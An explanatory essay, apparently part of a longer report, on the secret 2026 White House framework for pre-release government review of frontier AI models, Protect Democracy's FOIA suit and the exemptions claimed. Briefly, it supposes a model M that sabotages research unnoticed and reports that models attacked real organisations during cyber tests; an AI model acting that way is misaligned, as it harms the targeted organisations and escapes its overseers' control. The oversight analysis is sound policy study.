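The nonprofit Protect Democracy, which later sued to see the rules, summarises the order in its *Complaint* (2026). Under Section 3(a), agencies must create a classified process for deciding which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models". Section 3(b) gives them 60 days to write a voluntary framework for developers. A developer would ask the government whether its model was covered and, if so, give the government access up to 30 days before anyone else. Selected "trusted partners" could also use the model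 early.

The government soon showed that it could act without a company's agreement. According to the complaint, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June that led to the worldwide suspension of public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The bureau relied on an export power that no one had used on an AI model before, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. A company deciding whether to volunteer for a review would remember this, which may be why *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

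### What is known about the framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was finished by the deadline, The Next Web reports. An official acknowledged it was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, White House staff went through it with invited companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would receive the details.

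Under the order, the framework is supposed to set rules for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk while the government has access to a model, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Other details come from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government would store models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and that officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) relays a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft. They reportedly persuaded the White House to let developers continue A/B testing (comparing two versions of a product) without interference. The framework reportedly covers only proprietary models, though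 the administration was considering adding open ones.

So far as is known, the review looks for security risks and does not assess a written argument that a model is aligned. None of the published accounts mentions a safety case. The classified benchmark measures advanced cyber abilities. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of much of the work, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website.

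In the earlier example of model M, government testers would want to know whether M could break into a computer network, but would not necessarily ask how often it sabotages research or whether staff would notice. The review also takes place before release, so M could finish its six months with the safety team without being reviewed. Testers might still find misaligned behaviour, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. But a model that behaved well in a cyber test could still sabotage research elsewhere.

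### Secret evidence, criteria and outcomes

Confidentiality can cover the developer's evidence, the reviewer's criteria or the outcome of the review. In British offshore regulation, it mainly covers the evidence, because HSE publishes its guidance and a platform can operate only if its safety case has been accepted. The White House largely keeps all three confidential.

| What is secret | What it would mean for M | What the public knows about real reviews |
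|---|---|---|
| Evidence | M itself, the developer's own results and the government's test results | Only what a company or the government chooses to release |
| Criteria | How capable M must be to count as "covered", and what happens if it is | The general terms of the order; the benchmark and threshold are classified and the framework is unpublished |
| Outcome | What worried officials and whether the developer changed anything | Occasional statements by companies |

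A trustworthy reviewer can read secret evidence on the public's behalf, but if the review criteria are secret, outsiders have no standard by which to judge the reviewer.

Suppose the government gives model M 100 simulated break-ins and M succeeds at 40. If the threshold is 30, M is a covered model and officials may want to limit early access to it, but if the threshold is 50, M is not covered. Someone who knew the threshold but not M's score could still argue that 50 was too lenient, or ask whether officials had used the same threshold for a rival's model. If the threshold and the score are both secret, officials could apply a threshold of 30 to one company and 50 to another without any outsider noticing.

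The physicists who challenged the Atomic Energy Commission in 1972 could attack its temperature limit because they knew what it was.

There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the criteria secret. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials feared most. But the order allows officials to share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some of the people best able to game the test may already know the threshold. Neither risk is a reason to withhold from the public which officials conduct the review or how a company can dispute the result.

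Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, makes much the same distinction in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). He accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he sees none for hiding how the programme works.

Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or say that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore depends on what companies choose to announce. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". He may be right, but the public can't learn from his remark what the testers found. A company with a worrying result would have little reason to mention its review, so the announcements are likely to make the programme look more reassuring than it is.

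### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had agreed to and the legal authority for the programme, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

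The cyber director's office replied on 17 August but did not agree to speed up the request or give a date for releasing anything, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The group appealed the next day and sued on 1 September. It argued that the information would be out of date within weeks, because companies kept releasing new models under rules the public could not see. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over what they could by the end of the month.

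The two sides came to an agreement in September, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records that told companies the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities
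- records of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

On 30 October, the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies in a letter. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. The fullest account of the letter is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

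| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

No index entry describes terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, so they remain the government's untested claims.

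### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national security, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) explains. In the letter, the government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, when he or she described the framework as unclassified. Perhaps only part of it is classified, or officials classified it later. The executive order that the court applied allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official's involvement. If only part of the framework is classified, the government would normally have to release the rest, but it says that no part can be released separately.

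Exemption 3 applies when another statute specifically protects the information, according to Mondaq's *FOIA Exemption 3 Applied To Documents Protected By Rule 6(e)*. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. The act could cover a company's report of a software flaw, but it is less obvious how it covers a framework that officials wrote.

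The government uses Exemption 4, the protection Boeing relied on for confidential business information, only for the messages about trusted partners. It says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This argument may well succeed, since companies often keep such lists private and the Boeing ruling also protects an agency's own words if they reveal a company's secrets. But the names would also show whom the government had chosen for early access.

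Exemption 5 protects some communications inside the government. The letter invokes three kinds: advice to the president, discussion before a decision, and legal advice. A draft executive order from nine days before the signing looks like part of the discussion before a decision, but the finished framework does not. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies can't use this exemption to hide the rules they apply. The government could argue that a voluntary framework isn't a rule.

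The White House showed the framework to companies, which also weakens the claim about advice to the president. In a different FOIA case, over a legal memo on military strikes, Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, held that the government can lose this protection by circulating a document beyond the president's inner circle. He ordered officials to tell him privately who had seen the memo. His decision in New York does not bind the court in Washington, but its reasoning would hurt the government's case here.

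Law360's *DHS Can Withhold Some Border Search Records, Judge Says* (2026) describes a ruling in Washington that agencies must release factual material, even from discussions before a decision, unless it is inextricably tied to opinions and deliberations. A judge could read the seven-page framework in private and decide whether any of it must be released.

### The reasons for secrecy and the replies

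The administration has argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is the government's best reason for confidentiality, but it applies only to the tests, not the whole procedure. The administration's defenders also say the framework is still changing, but the EU published three drafts of its Code of Practice while revising it, and readers could see what the drafters had added or dropped.

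Critics worry most about favouritism. Early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws would let a bank fix its own systems before attackers had the same tool. A rival left off the list of trusted partners would not know why. Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has a record of setting companies against each other and retaliating against AI companies. Nobody has shown that it chose trusted partners unfairly, but secrecy makes that difficult to prove and also prevents the government from showing that the choices were fair.

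The group also complains that no law expressly authorises the review. The only relevant record the government identified is the draft executive order. If companies are free to refuse, the government may not need much legal authority to accept access to their models, but it would need more if it threatened to block a release. Whether the lack of a statute matters therefore depends on how voluntary the review is, which is hard to judge without the framework's terms.

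Concern about the secrecy crosses party lines. Both the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI with banking, pointing out that a bank's outside auditors need to know how the rules define a violation.

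Congress has had trouble getting answers too. In August, senators asked the administration to explain its standards for restricting advanced models. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This would have made the procedure public while keeping sensitive tests secret. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A committee could then subpoena the framework. FOIA's exemptions don't apply to Congress, though the president might claim executive privilege.

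### Publication by the British and American testers

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models under confidential access but publishes some of its findings. In November 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor published a joint report on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered cyberattacks, biology and the model's safeguards. The report described how the model performed without disclosing every test task.

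Other people can also act on published findings. Members of Congress, for example, cited the British institute's test of Mythos 5 when they questioned Anthropic. The institute does not publish everything, so outsiders can't be sure how representative its published findings are.

CAISI has moved away from publishing its findings. In June, the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers. By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on models, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The investment site ValueTheMarkets says in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop for national security reasons. That account is weak evidence, but it would fit the secrecy around the framework.

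The centre, which the administration has since renamed, has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the AI industry. Supporters think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. If the centre still published its results, outsiders could at least look for signs of interference.

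### The September accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls and an outside auditor at each company. An auditor could examine evidence that a short government test would miss, such as records of M's behavior during its six months with the safety team.

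The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it gives the public no right to read what an auditor finds. Until Illinois's audit rules start in 2028, a company that signed the accord can largely decide how much of an auditor's criticism to publish.
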